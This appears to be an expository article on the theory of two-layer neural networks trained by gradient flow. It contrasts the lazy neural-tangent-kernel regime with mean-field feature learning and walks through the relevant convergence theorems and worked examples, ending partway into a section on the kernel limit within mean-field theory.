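# Fixed kernels or learned features: how two-layer neural networks behave under gradient flow

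## Two-layer networks, gradient flow and kernels

A two-layer neural network is the simplest kind of neural network with a hidden layer. It takes an input x, a list of d numbers, computes m simple functions of it, called neurons, and outputs a weighted sum of the results. Training adjusts the neurons and the weights until the network reproduces a set of examples. This can happen in two quite different ways. In one, the neurons stay close to their random initialization, and the network acts as a kernel method, an older type of learning algorithm that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. In the other, the neurons turn towards directions that matter for the data, and the network learns its own representation. Seemingly minor choices, such as a constant in front of the sum or the size of the initial weights, can determine which happens.

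Theory covers networks with fixed kernels much better than networks that learn features. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) describes kernel theory as a complete account of training, generalization and Bayesian inference, and finds no comparable toolkit for feature learning.

### The network and its training

The network computes

f(x) = s · Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x),

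where j runs from 1 to m. Neuron j has a vector of input weights w_j, with d entries, and a single output weight a_j. The w_j are also called the hidden weights, and m is the width. The output scale s is a constant that training leaves alone; the usual choices are 1/√m and 1/m. Altogether there are m(d + 1) trainable numbers, and θ stands for the whole list.

The activation function σ makes the network nonlinear. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(z) = max(z, 0). A ReLU neuron's output is zero on one side of the plane w_j·x = 0 and grows linearly on the other, so the direction of w_j determines which inputs activate the neuron. The derivative σ' is 1 where the neuron is active and 0 where it is not.

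The data are n samples, each an input x_i with a target value y_i. Under the square loss, the training loss is

L(θ) = (1/2n) · Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)².

The population loss is the same quantity averaged over fresh samples from the source of the data, and it measures how well the network predicts. The distinction matters because a network with many more weights than samples usually has many weight settings with zero training loss, and their population losses can differ greatly. So it is not enough to know that training fits the data; one has to know which fit it finds. (Some theorems let training act on the population loss directly, as if data were unlimited.)

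Gradient descent lowers the training loss by repeated small steps against its gradient. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

The limit replaces a long sequence of updates with one differential equation. In *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) urge some care with it in general, but note that it often approximates ordinary and stochastic gradient descent well for step sizes that shrink as an inverse power of d. The shape of the loss remains a difficulty. The loss is convex in the outputs f(x_i) but not in the weights, because each a_j multiplies a nonlinear function of w_j.

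### Kernel regression

A kernel K(x, x') measures the similarity of two inputs as an inner product of their features, K(x, x') = φ(x)·φ(x'), for some feature map φ. Kernel regression fits a function h(x) = b·φ(x), which is linear in the features but usually not in x. If many coefficient vectors b fit the data, it uses the shortest one.

Suppose there is one sample, x = 1 with target y = 1, and two features, x and x²/2. Then h(x) = b₁x + b₂x²/2, and every b with b₁ + b₂/2 = 1 fits. The line h(x) = x has a coefficient vector of length 1, and the parabola h(x) = x² has one of length 2. The shortest fitting vector is (0.8, 0.4), with length about 0.89. It gives h(x) = 0.8x + 0.2x², which predicts 2.4 at the new input x = 2. If the second feature is 2x² instead of x²/2, the shortest fitting vector gives h(x) = 0.2x + 0.8x², and the prediction at x = 2 becomes 3.6. Both pairs of features can express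 the same functions, so the predictions differ only because the second feature was rescaled.

The length of the shortest b that produces a function h is its RKHS norm. The initials stand for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of all functions that the features can produce with finite coefficients. Kernel regression without a penalty therefore returns the interpolating function of least RKHS norm, and kernel ridge regression minimizes the sum of squared errors plus λ times the squared norm. In both cases the answer needs only the kernel, not the features:

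h(x) = Σ_i c_i K(x, x_i), with c = (K + λI)⁻¹y,

where K inside the bracket is the n × n matrix of similarities between the training inputs. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, work through a larger version of the toy example with Legendre polynomials as features. The polynomials of higher degree are smaller features there, so gradient descent in effect fits the low degrees first and leaves the high degrees to mop up the remainder.

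### Random features

A two-layer network becomes a kernel method if we draw the hidden weights at random, keep them fixed, and train only the output weights a_j. This is the random-feature model. Its features are s·σ(w_j·x), its kernel is s² Σ_j σ(w_j·x)σ(w_j·x'), and the loss is convex in the a_j. The learned function can vary with x in complicated ways, but it bends only along the planes set by the random draw, which doesn't depend on the task.

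Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, used a model of this kind as a step toward analysing full networks. For a model linear in its trained parameters, gradient descent on the parameters is exactly kernel gradient descent on the function, at any width. With s = 1/√m, the kernel is an average over m independent neurons, so by the law of large numbers it converges to a fixed, non-random kernel as m grows. In a full network, the hidden weights are trained too, so the features can change during training.

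### The tangent kernel

How far this spoils the kernel picture can be read off from an exact equation for the output. Written out, gradient flow moves the weights by

dθ/dt = −(1/n) · Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) ∇f(x_i),

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output at x with respect to all the weights. By the chain rule the output at any input x, inside the training set or not, changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dθ/dt. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

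df(x)/dt = −(1/n) · Σ_i K_t(x, x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i), with K_t(x, x') = ∇f(x)·∇f(x').

K_t is the tangent kernel at time t, which Jacot and colleagues introduced as the neural tangent kernel. Each training sample changes the output at x in proportion to both the sample's current error and the kernel value between the sample and x. This is exact at any width. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) remarks that an object derived in three lines of algebra must be fundamental, but it looks hopeless to work with because it sums over every parameter, changes during training, and depends on the random initial weights.

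For two layers the kernel is at least explicit. The derivative of f(x) with respect to a_j is s·σ(w_j·x), and with respect to w_j it is s·a_j σ'(w_j·x)x. Multiplying the derivatives at x by those at x' and summing gives two parts:

K_t(x, x') = s² Σ_j σ(w_j·x) σ(w_j·x') + s² (x·x') Σ_j a_j² σ'(w_j·x) σ'(w_j·x').

The first sum comes from training the output weights and is the random-feature kernel evaluated at the current hidden weights. The second comes from training the hidden weights. With ReLU, the product of the two derivatives is 1 if neuron j is active on both inputs and 0 otherwise, so the second sum adds up a_j² over the neurons active on both inputs and multiplies the total by x·x'. A neuron with a_j = 0 contributes nothing to this sum, because changing its input weights would not change the output. If the two layers train at different speeds, each sum is multiplied by its layer's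 learning rate.

At initialization, the sums have closed forms in the limit of large width. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) give them for ReLU with s = 1/√m in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. For standard normal weights and two inputs of length one at an angle φ, the output-weight part is (sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ)/(2π) and the hidden-weight part is (π − φ) cos φ/(2π). Both equal 1/2 when the inputs coincide. At a right angle, the output-weight part is about 0.16 and the hidden-weight part is zero. The initial kernel depends only on the angle between these inputs, so it treats all directions of the input space alike, including those that don't affect the target.

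### Two regimes

The question is now a precise one. Between the start of training and its end, does K_t stay close to K_0?

Suppose it does. Then the output equation is linear and easy to solve. The errors on the training set shrink exponentially, each at a rate set by an eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, and if that matrix is invertible the network ends at

f_∞(x) = f_0(x) + k(x)·K⁻¹(y − f_0),

where k(x) lists the similarities K_0(x, x_i), K is the matrix of K_0 on the training inputs, and f_0 inside the bracket lists the initial outputs there. This is kernel regression on whatever the initial network left unexplained. A standard trick removes the offset f_0: create the neurons in pairs with equal input weights and opposite output weights, so that the initial output is zero everywhere. Training then finds the interpolating function of least RKHS norm, and, as Woodworth, Golan and colleagues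 (2019), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, point out, it can learn only what some kernel method could learn. This is the lazy regime, or kernel regime. Here the network follows its linearization, the first-order expansion of f in the weights around their initial values.

If K_t changes in a way that depends on the data, the regression formula with K_0 no longer gives the trained network's predictions, because the network has also learned the similarity between inputs. This is the feature-learning regime, which many papers call rich or active. In the toy example, training changes the size of the features while it fits the coefficients.

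*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) defines a network as being in the linear regime when the time derivative of the kernel between any input and each training point is zero, and as learning features otherwise. By this definition, nearly every finite-width network learns features, since its kernel drifts at least a little. In practice, the regimes are two ends of a scale. A change in K_t should also count as feature learning only if it alters the relative similarities between inputs, because doubling the kernel everywhere would speed up training but lead to the same function.

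Chizat and colleagues illustrated both extremes with an example in two dimensions. They trained a network of 20 ReLU neurons on 15 points whose targets came from a "teacher" network with three neurons. The neurons moved to the directions of the teacher's neurons when the initial weights were small, but hardly moved when the initial weights were large. The training loss came close to zero in both cases.

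The question arose in 2018 and 2019, when two theories of very wide networks reached different conclusions. Jacot and colleagues proved that under their scaling, which for two layers means s = 1/√m, the tangent kernel stays constant during training as the width goes to infinity. In the mean-field theory of the same year, s = 1/m and the hidden weights keep moving at any width. Chizat and colleagues traced the disagreement to the scale of the output rather than the width. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

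### Moving weights, changing kernels, useful features

"Feature learning" can mean that the weights moved, that the kernel changed, or that the new features help. Weight movement doesn't guarantee that the kernel changed, and a changed kernel doesn't guarantee that the new features help.

In the random-feature model, the output weights can move any distance without changing the kernel. Hidden weights can also move with little effect on the kernel. Jacot and colleagues note that in their limit, each hidden neuron's activation changes less as the width grows, but the changes add up, and the lower layers still contribute fully to the fit. The hidden layer then helps reduce the loss without forming a new representation. The full tangent kernel can also change while every w_j stays fixed, because growth in some of the output weights changes the factors a_j² in its second part. A measured change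 in the kernel therefore does not by itself show that the hidden weight vectors have changed direction.

Whether the change helps depends on the task. Lavie and colleagues expect the largest savings in data where the initial kernel fits the target badly and training aligns it with the target. But *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini and Vanden-Eijnden, 2022) starts from the observation that, in image classification, feature learning helps modern architectures but harms fully connected networks trained on the same images. The paper's explanation is that feature learning can concentrate the network on fewer neurons. This helps when the target varies along only a few directions, but hurts when the target is smooth or constant along directions where a sparse set of neurons produces a rougher function.

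*Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) scores the richness of training dynamics, meaning how far they depart from the lazy regime, without using accuracy. Richer dynamics did not improve generalization in one experiment, which trained a four-layer network on a version of the MNIST handwritten digits with encoded labels.

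## How a network can fit data while its hidden layer barely moves

A wide network can change its output substantially without moving any single neuron far, because many small changes add up. Take an input x of length one and a ReLU network whose output weights a_j are all +1 or −1. Draw the hidden weights from a standard normal distribution and train only those. About half of the m neurons are active on x. The gradient of the output with respect to an active neuron's weights is s·a_j·x, so raising the output means moving w_j along x when a_j = +1 and against x when a_j = −1. In both cases a move of length δ adds s·δ to the output. The m/2 active neurons together add s·δ·m/2, so raising the output by 1 takes

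δ = 2/(s·m).

Under NTK scaling, s = 1/√m, δ is 0.02 at m = 10,000, which is tiny compared with w_j·x, whose size is typically 1. The only neurons that switch off are those with a_j = −1 and w_j·x between 0 and 0.02, about 0.4% of the total, so the tangent kernel hardly changes. Under mean-field scaling, s = 1/m, δ is 2 at the same width, and the linear estimate is no longer accurate. About 95% of the active neurons with a_j = −1 would reach zero before moving that far, and a ReLU neuron's output can't fall below zero. Moving every active neuron by 2 therefore raises the network's output by only about 0.7.

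At initialization, the signs of the a_j are random, so the neurons' contributions mostly cancel and the output has size about 0.7·s·√m. During training, each neuron moves in the direction that reduces the loss, so the effects of these small moves on the output add up. Under NTK scaling, the combined displacement of all the hidden weights has length √2 in this example, whatever the width. The initial weights have a total length of about √(md), so the relative displacement shrinks as the network widens.

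Whether a hidden layer has "barely moved" depends partly on how movement is measured. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) trained ReLU networks with two hidden layels on text. At width 10,000, the last hidden layer's activations moved a total distance of 4.9 on average, while the largest change in a single activation averaged about 0.1. They argue that the split between lazy and feature-learning regimes is too simple, but accept that with one hidden layer the features stay fixed in the infinite-width limit. Their evidence is mixed because at width 30,000 the total distance rose to 10.6, but the largest single change also rose, to 0.14, when the theory predicts that it shrinks.

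### The theorem for infinite width

Jacot and colleagues showed that the tangent kernel stays constant in very wide networks. More precisely, under NTK scaling, the kernel converges in probability to its fixed limit as the width goes to infinity, uniformly over any fixed time interval from 0 to T.

The theorem assumes standard normal initial weights and an activation function with bounded first and second derivatives. It also assumes that the training errors, added up over the interval, stay bounded as the width grows. This holds for the square loss because gradient flow never increases the error. For deep networks, the theorem also requires the widths to go to infinity one layer after another, but this doesn't matter with a single hidden layer. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero, though Jacot and colleagues expected the result to hold without the smoothness assumption.

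The proof tracks one neuron at a time. The neuron's output weight changes at a rate proportional to its activation, and its activation changes at a rate proportional to its output weight. Each can therefore amplify the other, but both rates include a factor of 1/√m, so over a fixed time both quantities change by order 1/√m. The kernel averages products of these quantities over neurons, so it also changes by order 1/√m.

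When the kernel is constant, each eigenvalue of the kernel matrix sets how fast the error shrinks along its eigenvector, and the eigenvalues can differ greatly. For 512 handwritten digits from MNIST, Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The error along the first eigenvector, which is almost a constant function, therefore shrinks about 42 times as fast as the error along the second. They suggest this as a reason to stop training early, because the parts of the error that shrink slowly tend to be the noisier ones.

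Training can fit the data completely only if every eigenvalue is positive. Jacot and colleagues proved that the limiting kernel has this property for distinct inputs on the unit sphere when the activation is not a polynomial. But their theorem on training holds for a fixed time as the width goes to infinity, so it doesn't establish how wide a network must be to train all the way to zero loss.

### A finite width that is enough

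Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, answered that question for two-layer ReLU networks. They used NTK scaling, standard normal hidden weights and random output weights of ±1, which they first kept fixed. The inputs have length one and the targets are bounded. With the output weights fixed, the tangent kernel matrix has the entries

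H_ij = (x_i·x_j) × (the fraction of neurons active on both x_i and x_j).

Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix in the limit of infinite width. Du and colleagues proved that λ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. They then proved that if m is at least a constant times n⁶/(λ₀⁴p³), then with probability at least 1 − p the squared training error satisfies

‖f_t − y‖² ≤ e^(−λ₀t) ‖f_0 − y‖² at all times t,

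where f_t lists the outputs on the training inputs. (Their loss sums the squared errors. With the averaged loss L(θ), the exponent is −λ₀t/n.)

If two inputs are at a right angle, λ₀ is 1/2. If the angle between them is 0.1 radians, λ₀ falls to about 0.018, and the corresponding eigenvector is (1, −1). This means the network is slow to learn different outputs for the two nearly identical inputs, because almost every neuron active on one is active on the other. The factor 1/λ₀⁴ in the width requirement is about 550,000 times larger for this pair than for the inputs at a right angle.

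The proof must avoid circular reasoning. The errors shrink exponentially as long as the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ₀/2. The eigenvalue stays above that bound if the weights remain near their starting point, and the weights remain near it if the errors shrink quickly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the usual solution as a bootstrap, in which one assumes stability up to some time, derives a tighter bound on the weights' movement than the one assumed, and concludes that stability holds for all time.

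For the ReLU network, the steps are as follows:

- Suppose that every neuron stays within a distance R of its initial weights. It can then switch on or off for x_i only if w_j·x_i started within R of zero, which has probability at most 0.8R. If R is a small multiple of pλ₀/n², so few neurons switch that the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ₀/2.
- While it does, the errors decay exponentially. A neuron's speed is at most √(n/m) times the length of the error vector, so the total distance it travels is at most of order √n·‖f_0 − y‖/(√m·λ₀).
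- For large enough m, this distance is smaller than R. No neuron can then be the first to travel as far as R, and the eigenvalue bound holds forever.

The required width m depends on the fourth power of λ₀ because a smaller λ₀ both lowers the limit R and prolongs training, which lets the neurons move further. To keep their movement below R, √m has to grow like 1/λ₀², so m has to grow like 1/λ₀⁴.

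Du and colleagues extended the result to gradient descent with small steps. They also extended it to training both layers, though this requires the width to be larger by a logarithmic factor. Because the theorem holds for arbitrary targets, including random labels, it explains why training succeeds but not how well the network predicts on new inputs.

The required width is enormous, since the factor n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸ when n = 1,000. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Oymak and Soltanolkotabi later relaxed the requirement so that the square root of the number of parameters has to exceed the number of samples. Taken at face value, that would mean about 1,000 neurons for 1,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions. For the logistic loss, Ji and Telgarsky reduced the required width to a power of a logarithm.

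*Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) finds that the convergence rate based on the smallest eigenvalue is also pessimistic compared with actual training curves. We would expect this from the eigenvector picture, since λ₀ describes the error that decays most slowly, and real targets may have only a small component in that direction.

*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of this argument in Lean 4 for two-layer networks with the smooth activation tanh. The proof assumes only that λ₀ > 0 about the data, but it requires widths far above those used in practice. The paper also corrects a detail of the informal argument. A limit on how far each weight moves separately is too weak to give the expected accuracy of the linearization, so the proof needs a limit on the total length of the displacement.

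### A criterion for laziness

These results concern wide networks, but Chizat and colleagues showed that the same behaviour can occur in almost any differentiable model. Let h(w) be the function that the model computes with weights w, w₀ the initial weights and y* the target. For the square loss, their criterion for lazy training is that

κ = ‖h(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1. Dh is the first derivative of the output with respect to the weights, and D²h is the second, which measures how fast the first one changes.

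The formula for κ follows from a rough estimate of how far the weights must move. The output has to change by ‖h(w₀) − y*‖, and it changes by about ‖Dh‖ per unit of movement, so the weights move a distance of about ‖h(w₀) − y*‖/‖Dh‖. Over that distance, Dh changes by up to ‖D²h‖ times that distance. Dividing this change by ‖Dh‖ gives the relative change, κ. If κ is small, the model can reach its target before its derivative, and hence its tangent kernel, has changed appreciably. A small κ is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary.

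Multiplying the model's output by a constant α scales both derivatives by α, so the ratio ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖² falls by a factor of α. If the initial error doesn't grow, κ falls like 1/α.

A model with a single weight illustrates this. Let its output be α(w² − 1), with initial weight w = 1 and target 1. Then κ = 1/(2α), and training ends at w = √(1 + 1/α). For α = 1, the weight moves to 1.41 and the slope of the output grows by 41%. For α = 100, the weight moves to only 1.005 and the slope grows by 0.5%.

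For two-layer networks with smooth activations and independent initial neurons whose outputs average to zero, Chizat and colleagues derived the bound

κ ≲ m^(−1/2) + (m·s)^(−1)

for the expected value of κ at large m, leaving out constants. It combines three estimates. The initial output has size s√m, because random contributions cancel. The squared first derivative ‖Dh‖² grows like m·s², because every neuron adds to it. The second derivative is only of order s, since each neuron has its own weights and the curvatures of different neurons don't combine. Dividing the initial output's share of the error by the other quantities gives m^(−1/2), and the target's share gives (m·s)^(−1).

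Training therefore becomes lazy as the width m grows whenever m·s goes to infinity. At m = 10,000, the bound is 0.02 under NTK scaling and 1.01 under mean-field scaling, where it never falls below 1. Training also becomes lazy under scalings between these two, but this can require a very large width. With s = m^(−0.9), the term (m·s)^(−1) is still 0.4 at m = 10,000 and reaches 0.1 only at ten billion neurons.

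### Starting from zero output

Scaling up the output by a factor α makes κ fall to zero only if the initial error stays bounded as α grows. If h(w₀) is not zero, the initial error grows with α, and κ levels off.

Symmetrized initialization avoids this by pairing neurons with equal input weights and opposite output weights, so the initial output is zero at any scale. The network can still learn because the gradients don't cancel. The two output weights in a pair have the same gradient, while the two input-weight vectors have opposite gradients, so the neurons separate as soon as training starts. The kernel sums products of gradients at two inputs, and the opposite signs cancel in each product, so the initial kernel is the same as that of m/2 independent neurons with the output scale adjusted for their number. However, the network starts with half as many distinct neurons.

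We can also subtract the initial function and train h(w) − h(w₀), which works for deeper networks too. With either method, the initial function no longer adds a random offset to predictions on new inputs.

### How long the linearization stays accurate

Chizat and colleagues proved four theorems that compare gradient flow on the scaled model αh with gradient flow on its linearization. They divide the loss by α², so that training speeds stay comparable as α grows. All four theorems require the derivative Dh to be locally Lipschitz, which means that near any point, Dh changes by at most a constant times the change in the parameters.

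Theorem 2.2, the most general, assumes zero initial output and a fixed time horizon T, but doesn't require a convex loss. As α grows, the weights move by order 1/α. The outputs of the model and its linearization differ by order 1/α, and their weights differ by order 1/α². However, the constants in these bounds can grow exponentially with T.

For the square loss, Theorem 2.3 replaces the exponential with an explicit bound. After a time equivalent to K gradient steps, the gap between the two outputs, relative to the initial error, is at most about K²κ, where κ is computed from bounds on the derivatives near w₀. The initial output need not be zero, though a large one raises κ. The bound loosens quickly with time, and for κ = 0.01 it equals the initial error after ten steps. Chizat and colleagues consider it most useful for large or badly conditioned problems, where training usually stops long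 before convergence.

Theorem 2.4 removes the time limit. It requires a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola in every direction of the outputs, as the square loss does. The model must also be overparameterized, meaning that small weight changes at w₀ can produce any small change in the training outputs. For a finite training set, this holds exactly when the kernel matrix is invertible. If the initial output is small enough and α large enough, the loss then converges exponentially to its global minimum. With zero initial output, the trained model also stays within order 1/α of its linearization at all times.

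Theorem 2.5 drops the assumption of overparameterization but still requires a strongly convex loss and zero initial output. It also assumes that the number of independent directions in which the weights can change the output is constant near w₀, which is typically true. For large enough α, gradient flow still converges exponentially, but only to a local minimum.

### Scale, not width

The single-weight model above becomes lazy when its output is large enough, even though it has no width. In a neural network, width matters because the normalization depends on it. Zhao suggests thinking of a wider network as one with duplicated neurons, and in the simplest version the calculation is exact. If we replace each neuron with k identical copies and keep s = 1/√width, the sum grows by a factor of k and s shrinks by a factor of √k, so the output grows by a factor of √k. The copies receive the same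 gradients, so they stay identical. The duplicated network therefore follows the same path as the original with its output multiplied by α = √k and its loss divided by k, which is the setting of the four theorems.

Duplication makes the network lazier without adding new features. If s = 1/width instead, the copies leave the output unchanged. Each copy follows the same path as the original, k times more slowly, so the network does not become lazier.

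Unlike duplicating existing neurons, adding new random ones brings the initial kernel closer to its infinite-width limit. Du and colleagues needed this to guarantee that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive at the start of training. So width can help a lazy network fit its training data, but it doesn't make the network lazy by itself.

### Poor local minima at finite width

The local minimum in Theorem 2.5 matters most when training uses the population loss, because a network with finitely many weights cannot then adjust its output at every input independently. Near w₀ it can produce only combinations of its m(d + 1) tangent features. A lazy network ends up close to the best of these combinations, even if weights further away would fit much better.

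Suppose a symmetrized pair of ReLU neurons starts with shared input weights w₀, and the target is a single ReLU neuron, max(v·x, 0), where v has length one. The inputs are standard normal, and w₀ is perpendicular to v, as random directions nearly are in high dimension. The pair can represent the target exactly if one neuron turns to v, with its length adjusted for the output scale, and the other shrinks to zero. In the lazy limit neither neuron turns, so the pair can produce only functions that are linear where w₀·x > 0 and zero elsewhere. Training reduces the mean squared error from 0.5 to about 0.32, the lowest these functions can reach.

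On a finite training set, this failure can appear only in predictions on new inputs, because lazy training brings the training loss to zero if the network has enough weights to satisfy Theorem 2.4. More neurons reduce the problem by adding tangent features. As Chizat and colleagues note, the lazy population loss approaches its minimum as width grows if the limiting kernel can approximate every function, but this may be unreasonably slow in high dimension.

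## The averaged scaling, in which hidden weights keep moving at any width

Under mean-field scaling, s = 1/m, the output is an average over neurons, and extra width does not make training lazy. In a simple example, the only training sample is x = 1 with target y = 1, and the hidden weights of the ReLU neurons all start at 1. Half of the neurons have output weight +1 and half have −1, so the initial output is zero. The neurons within each half stay identical during training. If p is the size of the weights in the positive half and q the size in the negative half, the output is (p² − q²)/2. Gradient flow raises p and lowers q at the same relative rate, so pq stays at 1, and training ends at p ≈ 1.55 and q ≈ 0.64. This result does not depend on the number of neurons, because an average can change by 1 only if typical neurons change their outputs by about 1. Under NTK scaling with 10,000 neurons,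 p would end at 1.005.

### Neurons as particles

The weights of neuron j form a point θ_j = (a_j, w_j) in a space of d + 1 dimensions. A network is then a cloud of m points, or particles. Since the order of the neurons doesn't matter, the distribution μ of the points determines the output:

f(x) = ∫ a σ(w·x) dμ(a, w).

For m neurons, the integral is the average over the m points. The formula also applies to a smooth distribution, which describes an infinitely wide network.

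The output is linear in μ. If we combine two networks of equal width into one, its output is the average of their outputs. Since the square loss is convex in the outputs, it is also convex in μ.

The gradient of the loss with respect to one neuron's weights contains a factor 1/m, because each neuron supplies only 1/m of the output. Mean-field theory speeds up time by a factor of m to cancel it. Each neuron then moves according to

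dθ_j/dt = −∇J(θ_j), with J(θ) = (1/n) · Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) a σ(w·x_i).

Every neuron moves downhill on the potential J, which is low where a neuron's output would offset the network's current errors. As the neurons move, the errors change, and so does J.

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, split the potential into two parts:

J(θ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ') dμ(θ').

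V is minus the average product of the neuron's output and the target, so it draws neurons towards weights that fit the target. U is the average product of two neurons' outputs, so it pushes apart neurons that have similar outputs. Without U, all neurons would fit the same part of the target.

The distribution itself obeys the continuity equation,

∂μ_t/∂t = div(μ_t ∇J_t),

where J_t is the potential at time t. The same kind of equation describes a fluid that flows without gaining or losing mass: the share of neurons in any region changes only when neurons cross its boundary. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved that the distribution of a finite network follows this equation ever more closely as m grows, provided the neurons and the loss are smooth enough. It suffices to draw the initial weights independently from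 μ_0.

Three other groups derived the limit in the same year. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, proved it as a law of large numbers for stochastic gradient descent and showed that the trained neurons become statistically independent as the network grows. This is plausible because a single neuron hardly affects the potential in which the others move. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, derived an equation for the network's errors in which the kernel changes over time. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks*, gave a bound on the gap between a finite network and the limit that requires many more neurons than input dimensions.

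Mei and colleagues removed this dependence on dimension a year later. For bounded activations and fixed output weights, the difference in population loss up to time T is at most of order

e^(KT) · √(log m / m),

plus a term that vanishes for small steps. The constant K depends on how regular the data and activation are, but not on d. The exponential still limits the result. Ignoring the logarithm, squaring the number of neurons only doubles the time for which the bound is useful. When both layers train, T³ replaces T in the exponent.

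One application of the bound is a classification task with two Gaussian classes that have the same mean but different variances within an unknown subspace. Stochastic gradient descent comes within any chosen margin of the lowest possible loss, using a number of neurons that doesn't grow with d and a number of samples proportional to d. The earlier analysis also required the number of neurons to grow in proportion to d.

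### Wasserstein gradient flow

The continuity equation describes a gradient flow on distributions, which requires a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance is based on how far mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Each way of moving the mass has a total, which is the sum of each piece of mass times the square of the distance it moves. The Wasserstein distance is the square root of the smallest possible total.

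Peyré (2025), in *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning*, explains the flow through short steps. From the current distribution μ, each step of duration τ goes to the distribution ν that minimizes

(loss of ν) + (Wasserstein distance from μ to ν)²/(2τ).

The first term favours a lower loss and the second penalizes moving neurons far. As τ goes to zero, the steps converge to the Wasserstein gradient flow. For a finite network, this is ordinary gradient flow on the weights, with time sped up by a factor of m.

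The choice of distance explains why convexity in μ is not enough to guarantee that training succeeds. A method that could remove mass in one place and create it in another could mix the current distribution with a better one, and by convexity every such mixture has a lower loss. But gradient flow can only move neurons along continuous paths, and their gradients may be zero from the start. If all the hidden weights in the example with x = 1 were negative, every ReLU neuron would output zero and have zero gradient, so the weights would never change, even though a single neuron with a positive hidden weight could fit the sample.

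### The global convergence theorem

Chizat and Bach identified conditions under which the flow can't end in such a place. Their theorem for the ReLU-like case requires a smooth convex loss and three further conditions:

- Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by a positive number λ must multiply its output by λ². This property, 2-homogeneity, holds for a σ(w·x) with ReLU, because a and σ(w·x) each grow by a factor of λ.
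- The initial neurons must be spread out. More precisely, the support of μ_0 must separate a small sphere around the origin from a larger one, so that every continuous path between the two spheres crosses it. Neurons that cover an entire sphere satisfy this, but no finite set does.
- The distribution μ_t must converge to some limit as t goes to infinity.

The limit is then a global minimum of the loss over all distributions. The loss of a finite network also approaches this minimum as m and t go to infinity together, no matter which grows faster.

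Chizat and Bach proved a similar theorem for bounded activations such as the sigmoid, where only the output weight scales the neuron's output. For this theorem, it is enough to start all output weights at zero and spread the hidden weights over the whole space.

The third condition leaves a gap because the theorem doesn't prove that the flow converges. Chizat and Bach expect convergence when the weights stay bounded, but couldn't prove it under interesting assumptions. They also assume a technical regularity condition that excludes pathological potentials.

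ReLU needs extra care because its gradient is discontinuous at the kink. Chizat and Bach covered ReLU networks by writing each hidden weight as a signed square, u|u|, and fixing the sign of each neuron's output. According to Peyré, later work handled the usual parameterization. Bach and Chizat note in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) that this requires stronger assumptions on the data and the initialization.

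### Why the flow cannot stop too early

Bach and Chizat give a short proof for smooth 2-homogeneous neurons. It uses the fact that the potential J(θ) is also the rate at which the loss changes when we add a little mass at θ. Because the loss is convex in μ, a distribution is optimal exactly when J is zero wherever there are neurons and nonnegative everywhere else. A flow at rest guarantees only the first condition, so the proof has to rule out the case where no neurons remain in a direction in which adding them would lower the loss.

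Write each neuron as θ = rη, where r is its length and η its direction in the space of all its weights. By homogeneity, J(θ) = r²J(η), and the squared length changes at the rate

d(r²)/dt = −4J(η) · r².

A neuron therefore grows exponentially while it points in a direction with a constant negative potential. Suppose the flow converges to a distribution that is not optimal. The argument then runs as follows:

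- The limiting potential is negative in some direction. We can choose a level v < 0 and a region of directions where the potential is at most v, with a slope at the boundary that points neurons into the region.
- Once μ_t is close to its limit, the potential throughout the region is below v/2, and no neuron leaves.
- Some neurons are in the region at that time. The initial neurons cover all directions, and a smooth flow can stretch or compress them but can't open a hole in finite time.
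- The total squared length of the neurons in the region then grows at least like e^(2|v|t). It goes to infinity, which contradicts the assumption that the flow converges.

The spread-out initialization puts at least a few neurons in every useful direction, and homogeneity lets them grow. The theorem needs infinitely many neurons because a finite network may have none in one of those directions.

In experiments, moderate widths were often enough for training to succeed. Chizat and Bach trained ReLU networks in two dimensions on targets from a four-neuron teacher network. Training failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and 100. Bach and Chizat repeated the comparison in 100 dimensions with a ten-neuron teacher, running each width 30 times and counting a population loss below 0.001 as success. The success rate rose quickly towards 1 as the width increased beyond ten. Fixing the hidden weights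 on a grid and training only the output weights makes the problem convex, but the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with dimension.

### The kernel limit inside mean-field theory

Lazy training appears in the same theory if we multiply the output by a constant α, so that s = α/m. Setting α = √m gives NTK scaling. Mei and colleagues instead kept α fixed while m went to infinity, then studied what happens as α grows.

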